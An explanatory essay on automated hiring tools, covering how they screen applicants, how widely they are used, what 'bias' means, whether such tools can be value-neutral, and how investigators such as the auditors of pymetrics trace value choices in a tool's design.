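# Whether automated hiring tools can be value-neutral, and how bias built into them is detected

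## How hiring software screens applicants, and what bias in it means

Automated hiring tools are programs that find, score, rank or reject job applicants. Some apply fixed rules, such as requiring a licence. Others use machine learning to derive a scoring formula from examples, such as data on current employees. More recently, employers have begun using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to assess résumés. Vendors often present these tools as more neutral than a human recruiter because every applicant goes through the same procedure. Critics answer that people chose the procedure, and that their choices can disadvantage some applicants as consistently as a prejudiced recruiter would.

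### One application, stage by stage

Software can affect people's chances of getting a job before they apply. Advertising platforms choose who sees a job advertisement partly by predicting who will click on it, and sourcing tools search databases of profiles and suggest people for recruiters to contact. Someone who neither sees the advertisement nor hears from a recruiter may never apply, and then there will be no rejection to examine.

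If she does apply, her answers go into an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to follow applications. Many employers add a recruiting management system, which can also score candidates and schedule interviews. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, describes how employers configure the two systems to require an attribute, such as a bachelor's degree, or exclude one, such as a criminal conviction. The system then ranks the remaining applicants by preferences such as years of experience or keywords. One common filter excludes anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history. If the warehouse uses that filter, no recruiter will see the woman's application, even if she meets every other requirement.

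A parser also turns her résumé into data by splitting it into fields (employer, job title, dates, skills), and any mistake carries over to every later stage. For example, a misread date can make it look as if she had a gap in employment.

The software then scores the applicant. The simplest tools count matches between the résumé and the job description. A trained model estimates how closely an applicant resembles people whom the employer has hired or rated well. With a large language model, the recruiter or vendor doesn't have to train a new model for each job. They write an instruction, attach the job description and the résumé, and ask for a yes or no, a number, or a ranking of several applicants. The criteria come partly from the instruction and partly from associations the model learned from its training text, so they are harder to list than the rules in a filter.

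Some employers also test applicants with online games. The vendor pymetrics used 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million pymetrics applications for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% of applications fell in that group. The company kept game results for 330 days and reused them, so one set of results could affect applications to several employers.

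In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera, and software may score the answers. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from HireVue, a vendor of such interviews, in May 2023. Demand seems to be growing, which Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links to applicants' own use of AI.

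The remaining applications reach the recruiter, and the same score can be displayed differently from one employer to the next. Some pymetrics clients saw two categories, some saw red, yellow and green, and some saw five tiers. A person formally makes the decision, but each opening in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications on average, far too many to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is a reasonable assumption since they had no record of what hiring managers did next. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) describes similar pressure from volume, with AI filters rejecting the vast majority of applications.

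### How many employers use such tools

Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They cite *Hidden Workers*, where the figure has a narrower meaning.

In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, all at firms with at least 50 employees. They report that 94% of employers used a recruiting management system to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs, and 92% for high-skill jobs. But only 63% of the firms had such a system, so the 94% must be a share of those firms, which means that about 59% of all surveyed firms filtered or ranked middle-skill applicants this way. In the United States, 75% of firms had a system, so the American figure would be about 70% if those firms filtered or ranked as often as the others with a system.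 The survey leaves out smaller firms, and "filter or rank" includes using a simple rule about a certificate, which many readers would not call an algorithm.

Another figure from the same survey has also been stated too broadly. Joseph Fuller told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that half the companies in the United States have a filter against gaps in employment. The survey covered three countries, and it found that 48% of the firms already using a system to filter or rank applicants had such a filter for middle-skill jobs. Firms with that filter made up a little more than a quarter of all the firms surveyed.

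SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in human resources, and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with fewer than 100 employees, 33% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 60% of those with 5,000 or more. SHRM's main text gives the sample as 1,908 people and its note on method gives 1,722, but the discrepancy hardly affects the results. More importantly, all the respondents work in human resources, so the survey leaves out firms too small to employ such a person.

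*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much broader survey, conducted by the Census Bureau, to which about 117,000 US businesses responded. Only 18% of firms used AI in any business function, including hiring, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared that 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% from another survey of firms, which indicates how much the estimates depend on who is surveyed and how firms are counted. In Britain, Workplace Journal's *UK lagging behind in AI recruitment, YouGov finds* (2026) reports that 42% of human resources leaders used no AI in their work.

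Commercial surveys report higher rates of AI use. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports the result of a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé software. The survey counted managers rather than firms, and it included nearly any use of AI during recruitment. Only 6% of those managers said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review.

Perhaps a quarter of US organisations with human resources staff use AI in recruiting, and a larger share, probably well over half of mid-sized and large firms, filter applicants with some kind of software. The share of applications that encounter AI is higher than the share of employers that use it, because the large employers that use it most also attract many applications.

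### What "bias" can mean

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average over many cases differs from the true value. A model that predicts every applicant's future performance rating half a point too high is biased in this sense, but it harms no one in a ranking because the order stays the same. Auditors more often use the word for a difference in outcomes between groups, such as when a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women. That difference may or may not have an innocent explanation. In ordinary speech, a biased tool is one that unfairly puts some people at a disadvantage.

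A tool can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the supervisors at a firm underrate women, and a developer trains a model to predict the supervisors' ratings. The model can predict those ratings perfectly, with no statistical bias, and women will still lose jobs because of the supervisors' prejudice. Another tool may advance men and women at the same rate but reject carers of both sexes for no good reason.

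In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the moral sense of bias and defined it more exactly. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. They considered discrimination unfair when it denies people a good or an opportunity on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A random crash that loses one application isn't systematic, and a rule that rejects would-be lorry drivers who have no licence is systematic but not unfair, so neither counts as bias. Built-in bias is therefore a systematic and unfair disadvantage that comes from a tool's design, whether or not anyone intended it. Counting can show that a disadvantage is systematic, but showing that it is unfair also requires an argument about which grounds are reasonable for the job.

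Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. In her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane still treats their categories as central to the field's history.

*Preexisting* bias comes from social institutions and practices. For example, Amazon's experimental recruiting program, which Reuters reported on in 2018, penalised women. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

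*Technical* bias arises from the limits of the technology, including attempts to turn something human into a form a computer can match. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Fuller gives the example of military veterans, whose skills have different names from the ones employers search for. A veteran who can do the job may therefore fail the keyword test.

*Emergent* bias appears only when a system is in use, often because circumstances have changed since it was designed. A filter that rejects applicants with six-month gaps in employment is a plausible example. According to Fuller and colleagues, 2.5 million women and 1.8 million men had left the US working population during the pandemic by February 2021. When they looked for work again, a filter unchanged since 2019 would have rejected many more people than before, and more women than men.

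Real tools mix these kinds of bias. The gap filter also reflects an older distrust of people out of work, and it has no field for explaining a gap. Still, an investigator can use the categories to decide where to look. Preexisting bias may show in the training data, and technical bias in the form or the code, but no inspection before launch can rule out a bias that depends on who applies two years later.

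Birhane reports that some scholars object to the term "algorithmic bias" because it is an abstraction that makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental side effect and obscures who is responsible. Their objection is stronger against the purely statistical sense of "bias" than against a definition that includes the word "unfairly".

### Protected groups, proxies and the law

The law forbids employers to discriminate only on certain traits, and people who share one of these traits are called a protected group. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal statutes cover disability and age for people 40 and over. *Hidden Workers* discusses carers and people without degrees at length, but neither is a protected group under federal law. A filter that excludes them may be biased by Friedman and Nissenbaum's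 definition and still give them no legal claim, unless it also disproportionately excludes members of a protected group.

Hiring software can often pick up traits such as age and sex through proxies, which are pieces of information that stand in for others. Employers use some proxies deliberately, as when they treat a degree as a sign of skill or work ethic, but others come in unnoticed. A graduation year indicates age. A break in full-time work is a clue to sex, since women make up 90% of the Americans who work part time because of childcare, by Fuller and colleagues' figures. Removing the age and sex fields from the data therefore leaves other information that reveals them. With language models, the clue can be subtler. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that these models make racist associations based on a person's dialect even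 when the text never mentions race.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently on purpose because of a protected trait, for example by demanding more experience of women than of men. *Disparate impact* occurs, even without intent, when an employer applies the same practice to everyone but it selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate, and the employer cannot show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. As a rule of thumb, a rate is substantially lower if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. In the leading case on disparate impact, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because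 it had not shown that either requirement measured the ability to do the work.

If the warehouse set its gap filter to keep mothers out, that is disparate treatment. If nobody there was thinking about mothers, a woman rejected by the filter can argue only disparate impact, and for that she needs figures for the whole applicant pool, which she does not have. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even with the figures, a low selection rate can be enough to start an investigation without proving that the employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order did not repeal the statute, but they note that it put the whole theory of disparate impact under scrutiny, with unclear consequences for policy.

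Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. An employer who finds such a gap therefore has to fix it by changing what the tool measures or how it uses the result.

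## Whether a screening tool can be neutral about values

A vendor who calls a screening tool neutral may mean only that nobody at the company wanted to favour men over women. Often, though, "neutral" means that the software has no values in it at all. The public is divided on this. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 40% of respondents believed programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% believed programs would always reflect it.

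The neutrality thesis holds that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. A knife, for example, can be used to kill an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Boaz Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, though it remains common among the public and developers.

Joseph Pitt (2014) gives the fullest defence of neutrality in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. As Miller reconstructs the argument, if a bridge contained values, someone examining it could find them, but no one can. Pitt imagines looking at the plans of an overpass, which give its height and the depth of the roadbed, and sees no principled way to call one number a human value and the other a measurement. He concludes that bridges contain no values, or contain them only in the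 trivial sense that people made decisions while building them, as people do with everything. He also worries that blaming a machine lets people avoid blame for choosing to use it. Wayne Iba, in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, likewise wants to criticise what people do with technology, not the technology itself.

Sybren Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that Pitt's claim is about what is possible. Pitt holds that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute him. A critic can therefore accept that many tools are neutral and still reject Pitt's claim.

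### One rule for everyone

The idea that a hiring tool can be value-neutral has practical appeal. A screening tool applies one rule to every applicant, whereas a recruiter may be stricter with the last résumé of the day than with the first. An investigator with access can read the rule, or run it a thousand times on altered applications. The usual alternative is a human recruiter, who may well discriminate. If the results are still unfair, a defender of the software can blame the data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this argument in 2020 when he wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased".

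Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, quotes LeCun and responds with the example of alphabetical order, a rule that seems neutral. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes by surname but hired teachers too slowly to staff all the classes. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Correcting the data would not have solved this, because the children's names were already correct.

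Suppose a recruiter sorts 2,400 applications by surname and reads until she has found twenty good ones. She applies the same rule to everyone, but she never reaches applicants named Zhang. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Yet Stinson also once supervised an exam for about 80 students with Z surnames, nearly all of them Asian, and saw no injustice, since their room had the same desks and lighting as the others. So defenders of neutrality are right that alphabetical order favours nobody on its own. But a screening tool always uses its rule to give out interviews, which are scarce.

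The points about inspection and human recruiters are sound, but they don't show that a tool is neutral. Being able to inspect a tool is useful because the tool may be biased. And a tool can discriminate less than a recruiter while still depending on somebody's values. Johnson describes a similar argument about COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its defenders say that judges would be more biased without it. They may be right, and that would be a reason to prefer using COMPAS, but both procedures depend on values.

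### Whether a thing can have values in it

The critics' best-known example is from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). About two hundred overpasses on Long Island, New York, are unusually low. Some have only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had the bridges built this way to keep buses off his parkways, which kept out poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, and limited their access to the park at Jones Beach. Other scholars have disputed the history, as Miller and Heyndels acknowledge. But Heyndels reads the thesis as a claim of impossibility, and on that reading the dispute hardly matters, because a bridge that someone *could* have built for that purpose is enough to refute the claim.

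Winner's tomato harvester is closer to hiring software, because nobody had to intend harm. Researchers at the University of California perfected a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner found a long-standing pattern of agricultural research that favoured big business, rather than a plot. A defender of neutrality can reply that the machine's price and the economics of farming did the damage, and that small farmers could have shared one. This reply is partly persuasive, because a design can predictably disadvantage some people without it being obvious that the machine itself has values.

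By Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. His examples include city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. Hiring software will often fail the last condition. The warehouse can say that its filter against six-month gaps in employment is a quick way to estimate reliability, but the two sides disagree about whether that justification is reasonable. Miller presents the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a filter that fails it may still embody values.

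Heyndels has a better answer to Pitt, who looks for values in a bridge's bricks as if the bridge were only a physical object. A hammer's mass and shape can't explain why it is a bad hammer unless we also know what it is for. People can find out what things are for, for instance by reading a planner's letters. If investigators can identify a function from evidence, and people can approve or condemn that function, then the value is no harder to find than the function. This seems clearly right for software. Saying that the gap filter compares the time between two dates with the number six reveals no value, but it also leaves out that the filter determines whom the warehouse will consider for a job.

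Heyndels extends the argument to unintended effects, such as an HP camera's failure in 2009 to track a Black man's face when it tracked a white woman's. Here "embodies a value" now means little more than "contributes to inequality", and Pitt could accept the finding without giving up his thesis. The dispute is then mostly about words, and HP has the same reason to fix the camera whoever is right.

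Miller responds to Pitt's charge of triviality by arguing that values in a thing can outlast the people who put them there. He notes that in 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on 1970s computers with 8-inch floppy disks, and that organisations avoid replacing old programs that nobody fully understands. Deleting a filter is far easier than raising a bridge, but people can only delete a filter if they know it exists.

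### What a cutoff assumes

Johnson sets aside biased data and self-interested engineers, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free algorithm. She argues that the engineer could not, and her clearest argument comes from a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of his example, a manufacturer should be surer about a seat belt buckle than about a trouser belt buckle. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas later added that other people act on what scientists tell them, so scientists have a duty not to be reckless or negligent about possible errors.

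For a screening tool the argument goes like this:

1. No application proves that someone will do the job well. At best, the tool can estimate a probability, *p*.
2. To turn *p* into a decision, somebody has to say how high it must be.
3. Wherever the line is, the employer will interview some people who turn out to be unsuitable and reject some who would have been good. Moving the line means fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other.
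4. Choosing a line therefore requires a judgment about how bad each mistake is.

A little algebra makes the last step exact. Let *W* be the cost of a wasted interview and *M* the cost of missing a good applicant. Advancing someone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and rejecting her has an expected cost of *pM*. Advancing is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

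If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If missing a good applicant is three times as bad as wasting an interview, it is 0.25. Suppose ten applicants each have a *p* of 0.3. Interviewing them all wastes about seven interviews, and rejecting them all loses about three good workers. If the mistakes are equally bad, the employer should reject all ten, since three is less than seven. If losing a good worker is three times as bad, rejecting them all is as bad as wasting about nine interviews, so the employer should interview all ten, even though the applicants and the predictions are the same.

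Data can put a price on the employer's own losses, such as a manager's hour or an unfilled job, but counting only the employer's money is a choice. Suppose a wasted interview costs £100 and missing a good applicant costs the employer £100, which gives a cutoff of 0.5. Adding £200 for what the rejected applicant loses lowers the cutoff to 0.25. That £200 may be too much, since if she got the job somebody else would not. But records of past applicants can't determine how much of her loss the employer ought to count.

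Cutoffs used in practice can hide this judgment. Pymetrics used a cutoff of 0.5 on a score that measured how closely an applicant resembled a client's current staff. If the score were instead the probability that an applicant is good, the cutoff could be read as treating the rejection of a good applicant and the acceptance of a bad one as equally bad, but a resemblance score doesn't support that reading.

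### If the number of interviews is fixed

A good objection is that many employers have a fixed number of interviews to fill, rather than deciding whether each applicant is worth one. An employer with time for twenty sees the twenty applicants with the highest *p*, so the costs don't affect who is chosen.

The algebra supports them. If the employer interviews *k* people, the total expected cost is

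*kW* + *M* × (sum of *p* over all applicants) − (*W* + *M*) × (sum of *p* over those interviewed).

Choosing different people changes only the final sum. Whatever *W* and *M* are, choosing the *k* applicants with the highest *p* gives the lowest total, so the choice depends only on how applicants rank by *p*.

But someone chose to stop at twenty interviews. Suppose the twenty-first applicant has a *p* of 0.8. Unless the recruiter has no more time, stopping before that applicant makes sense only if missing a good applicant is at most a quarter as bad as wasting an interview. That may be true for the employer, which loses little by missing another strong candidate when it already has twenty for one opening, but the applicant loses as much as ever.

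The calculation also assumes that *M* is the same for everyone. An employer who thought it worse to turn away a good applicant who had been unemployed for a year would no longer rank by *p* alone. Treating all applicants' losses as equal is a judgment about fairness, though one that is easy to defend.

Someone also has to choose which outcome *p* is the probability of. A ranking by who will stay two years may look quite different from a ranking by who will please a supervisor. The estimates may be worst for people who seldom appear in the training data, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on improving those estimates. The reply removes the value judgment involved in setting a cutoff, but not these others.

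### Leaving the decision to the employer

A vendor can try to avoid the argument by supplying only a score and letting the employer decide what to do with it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should likewise assign probabilities to hypotheses and never accept or reject them. Rudner had already answered that announcing a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders say this confuses having a degree of confidence with performing an act. Johnson leaves the question open and allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey's view seems to need.

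Her more practical answer is that most of these programs go beyond estimating a probability and sort people into classes, as pymetrics did when it turned low scores into "do not recommend". She also cites research finding that risk scores sway judges' rulings, even though judges are formally free to ignore them. If a vendor knows that a recruiter with thousands of applications will treat a low score as a rejection, it can't plausibly claim that it left the decision to the recruiter.

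Johnson also makes a more ambitious argument, which she takes from the philosopher Helen Longino. Longino denies that anyone can cleanly separate social values from *epistemic* grounds, meaning grounds that bear on truth, such as accuracy and simplicity. If she is right, engineers can't choose between models on purely epistemic grounds, as they may say they do. Johnson illustrates this with the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice what they should. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity, with the male body as the standard. The example doesn't prove as much as she wants, because one can equally say that the trials failed on accuracy and that better science would have caught the error without any appeal to politics.

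In *Values in Machine Learning*, Tom Sterkenburg raises a related objection to Johnson's argument that data alone never settle what to predict about new cases, so engineers must add assumptions, which bring in values. Sterkenburg replies that engineers may make an assumption simply because it is what they believe about the subject, which is an epistemic reason. Even if nobody can ultimately justify the assumption, it doesn't follow that it must rest on a social value.

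Even so, Sterkenburg agrees that building a real system inevitably involves value judgments. His example is a seemingly apolitical one, a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits. Its developers trained it on zip codes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, and had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough for the purpose. Sterkenburg also distinguishes the learning algorithm, which produces a model from data, from the trained model. He thinks inductive risk arises most naturally in the decision that a trained model is good enough to use. So someone who doubts Longino's argument can still accept Johnson's conclusion about hiring tools on the basis of inductive risk alone.

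### Neutral in intention, in design, or in effect

Much of the disagreement comes from using "neutral" for different claims. A tool is neutral *in intention* if its makers didn't set out to favour anyone. This is often true but proves little. Winner notes that buses and buildings shut disabled people out of public life mostly through neglect rather than intent.

A tool is neutral *in design* if someone could build it without judging which things matter more than others. The argument from inductive risk rules this out for tools that decide who gets an interview.

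Neutrality *in effect* means the tool leaves no group worse off than another. An auditor can check this only from the tool's results, and must first choose which groups to compare and which measure to use, because a tool may pass on one measure and fail on another.

People can cause harm without intending it, as the Toronto school boards did. Intended harm can also fail to occur, as in an example from Pitt himself that Miller reports. If manufacturers had responded to Moses's low bridges by building lower buses, Black families would have reached the beach in spite of him.

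The most defensible part of the neutrality thesis is its point about blame. Software can't be guilty of anything, and Heyndels, who rejects the thesis, agrees that responsibility belongs to people. But vendors often want to conclude that it belongs only to the people who use the tool. This doesn't follow, because whoever picked the target or set the default cutoff also made a choice. Miller observes that arms dealers make the same inference when they describe themselves as suppliers of neutral tools.

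The thesis also holds in a narrow technical sense. Once people have chosen the target, the data and the number of interviews, sorting applicants from highest *p* to lowest adds hardly any further judgment, so a vendor can fairly call that step neutral.

### Value-laden without being unfair

Value judgments alone don't make a screening tool unfair. A tool is *value-laden* if building it required a judgment about what matters. It has built-in bias only if its design puts some applicants at a systematic and unfair disadvantage. Philosophers often cite sea dikes as value-laden technology because people build them for safety, and nobody considers that a fault. The licence rule for lorry drivers is fair too, though it puts other road users' safety ahead of some applicants' chances. Lowering a cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 puts applicants' chances ahead of a manager's time. An investigator who finds a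 value choice still has to determine whom it disadvantages and whether the grounds for it are reasonable for the job.

If designers can't avoid value choices, they can at least make them deliberately. This is the idea behind value-sensitive design, a method that emerged in the mid-1990s and owes much to Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the definition of bias used here. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes it as three kinds of investigation that designers repeat as the work goes on. For the warehouse's gap filter, the investigations might go as follows.

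The *conceptual* investigation identifies the values at stake and the people affected, including those who never use the system, such as the children or elderly parents an applicant left work to look after. The warehouse wants reliable staff, while applicants want to be judged on what they can do.

The *empirical* investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to learn what these people care about and what they do. A manager may say that gaps matter but, when shown good applicants with gaps, be glad to hire them. Simon and colleagues stress this difference between what people say and what they do.

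The *technical* investigation examines which values the design helps or hinders. A filter that rejects applicants on dates alone gives them no chance to explain. The design could instead ask for the reason and send the case to a recruiter, but recruiters would then have more to read, and applicants would be asked about their private lives.

The method exposes such conflicts, but it doesn't determine how much privacy to give up for a fairer hearing. Designers could follow every step and still build an unfair tool if they gave too much weight to the warehouse's convenience. But they would have had to choose that weight, and an investigator could ask them why they chose it.

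## Finding the value choices in how a tool is built

An investigator can ask designers to defend a choice only if she knows they made one, and the finished software rarely shows it. She can't tell from a score of 0.62, for example, whose ratings the model learned from or who set the threshold. She has to reconstruct the design from the vendor's documents and staff or, if she can get it, the code.

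Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, did this from the outside. They searched vendors' websites for what each assessment consisted of, what it predicted, what data the vendor had used, how the vendor had validated it (checked that scores relate to doing the job), and what the vendor promised about bias. For a single tool, an investigator can follow roughly the order in which developers work:

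1. The *target* is the quantity that the tool predicts, such as a supervisor's rating.
2. The *training examples* are the people whose records the model learned from.
3. The *inputs* are the facts about an applicant that the tool uses.
4. The *cutoff* is the score an applicant needs to go further.
5. The *fairness constraint*, if there is one, is a condition that the developer requires the tool to meet before release, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

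Beside each choice she writes down who made it, what the alternative was, and whom each option favours. Often the client made the choice. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors generally let the client decide what to predict, whether performance reviews, sales or length of stay. The alternative has to be feasible, since an employer can't train a model on sales figures it never kept.

The last answer begins as a guess, but someone who can retrain the model can test it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a method. When a model's results look unfair, the team lists the choices that may have contributed, changes one, such as the target, and checks whether the problem shrinks.

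### Two targets and four applicants

Suppose the warehouse has time to interview two of four applicants. Its vendor can train a model to predict either supervisors' ratings or who will stay a year. An employer could reasonably want either prediction. Suppose both models are accurate, so prediction errors play no part in the example.

| Applicant | Predicted rating (out of 100) | Chance of staying a year (%) | Average of the two |
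|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 55 | 70 |
| Ben | 80 | 45 | 62.5 |
| Chloe | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Dan | 60 | 70 | 65 |

If the target is the rating, the order is Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan, and the warehouse interviews Ana and Ben. If the target is staying a year, the order is Chloe, Dan, Ana, Ben, and the warehouse interviews Chloe and Dan. No applicant gets an interview under both targets. More testing wouldn't settle which model to use, because each correctly predicts a different outcome.

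If the tool averages the two numbers, Chloe and Ana get interviews. But weighting the numbers equally is also a choice. If the rating gets 90% of the weight, Ana and Ben are selected again.

The rating favours people whom supervisors like, and it carries over any prejudice the supervisors have. Whether someone stays a year depends partly on how the warehouse is run, though it looks more objective because payroll records it. If the warehouse changes shifts at a day's notice, parents with fixed childcare will tend to leave sooner, and the model will learn to give similar applicants low scores. An investigator might suggest leaving departures over shift changes out of the training data, if anyone recorded why people left.

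A prejudiced target can also make a later check for bias unreliable, because the auditor may compare the tool's predictions with the same prejudiced records. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Some of their models looked unbiased by the usual measures but still showed a gap of ten percentage points after the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data.

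### How pymetrics built its models

The games vendor pymetrics is unusually well documented. When it worked for a client, a pymetrics analyst first asked about the job and how the client measured performance in it. The client then had some of its employees play the games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes these employees as high performers, usually 50 to 100 of them, though Bommasani and colleagues mention no performance requirement. The tool scored applicants on how closely they resembled these employees, which *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) calls a "fit-to-role" score. Predicting applicants' later performance would have been more direct, but the client would have had to hire people first and wait for the results.

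Because pymetrics compared these employees with past players from its database, the model learned what distinguished the client's staff from outsiders, which may not be what distinguishes good employees from poor ones. If a firm has hired mostly cautious people for twenty years, caution will set its staff apart from the people in the database whether or not cautious people do the job better. Comparing the firm's stronger employees with its weaker ones would largely remove traits that both groups share. But the model would then have no data on the kinds of people the firm never hires, and many firms have too few employees in one role to divide them into two groups.

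To train the model, pymetrics used its own version of a support vector machine. Roughly, this kind of algorithm treats each person as a point in space, with one coordinate for each input, and looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. The code that Wilson and colleagues examined used 64 inputs, all from the games. An applicant's score depended on where her point lay relative to the boundary.

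Bommasani and colleagues consider the choice of employees the main way a client influenced the model. Suppose a firm nominates the 60 salespeople with the highest revenue, and they take more risks in the games than the people from the database. The model will then tend to reward risk-taking. If the firm instead nominates the 60 who draw the fewest complaints, and they play cautiously, the model may reward caution. An applicant with the same game results could pass under one list and fail under the other, even if nobody at the firm expressed any view about risk.

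When a hiring tool uses games as inputs, people with unimpressive résumés may do better than they would with a keyword filter, because a game doesn't record employment gaps or university names. People who play badly for reasons unrelated to the job may do worse, though pymetrics offered accommodations for colour-blindness and dyslexia.

Wilson and colleagues report that applicants were usually "not recommended" below the 50th percentile, "recommended" between the 50th and 70th, and "highly recommended" above that, though clients could change these cutoffs. The 0.5 cutoff that Bommasani and colleagues report may be the 50th percentile, since they call the score probabilistic in one passage and a percentile in another. The difference between a probability and a percentile matters to an applicant because a percentile only measures how she compares with other players, and half of any group falls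 below its middle even if everyone in it could do the job. A client that raised the cutoff from the 50th to the 70th percentile would save its recruiters time, but the applicants in between would lose their recommendation.

Pymetrics used the four-fifths rule as its fairness constraint. It tested each model on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had volunteered their sex and race, and it balanced the set so that each group was equally represented. The software searched for the combination of inputs that predicted best with the least bias, and a finished model needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both percentile lines. If no model was both fair and accurate enough, the analyst could go back to the client and reconsider which employees to base the model on.

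The constraint covered men, women and five racial or ethnic categories, but not age, disability or combinations such as Black women. Suppose a model advances 50% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. Overall, it advances 55% of men and 50% of women, and 55% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, so both impact ratios are about 0.91. Yet Black women advance at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

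Raghavan and colleagues point out that when a vendor meets the constraint by removing inputs associated with sex or race, it may lose information that helps to rank people within each group. Adjusting scores separately by group would preserve those rankings, but US law forbids it.

### What the inspection of pymetrics could establish

In summer 2020, computer scientists from Northeastern University inspected the code to check whether pymetrics enforced its constraint as claimed. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, is the full report, and the 2021 paper is a shorter account with four pymetrics employees as co-authors. The company gave the inspectors a blank template and seven completed notebooks, the files in which its data scientists had built models for clients. It had picked five at random from recent work and included a sixth because the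 client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness testing. Only the seventh came with its data, and the inspectors spent most of their time on it.

They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for all seven groups. The training data contained no demographic information or obvious proxies for it, such as postcodes.

The inspectors then tried to trick the system with manipulated employee data. A dishonest client might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and submit the results as if they came from a whole team. They couldn't get a biased model past the fairness test this way. Every path through the code led to that test, and the search either corrected the bias or found no acceptable model.

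However, a pymetrics data scientist could have bypassed the test, because the software didn't prevent anyone from uploading an unchecked model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The inspectors thought this gave reasonable protection, since a deliberate violation would take two people.

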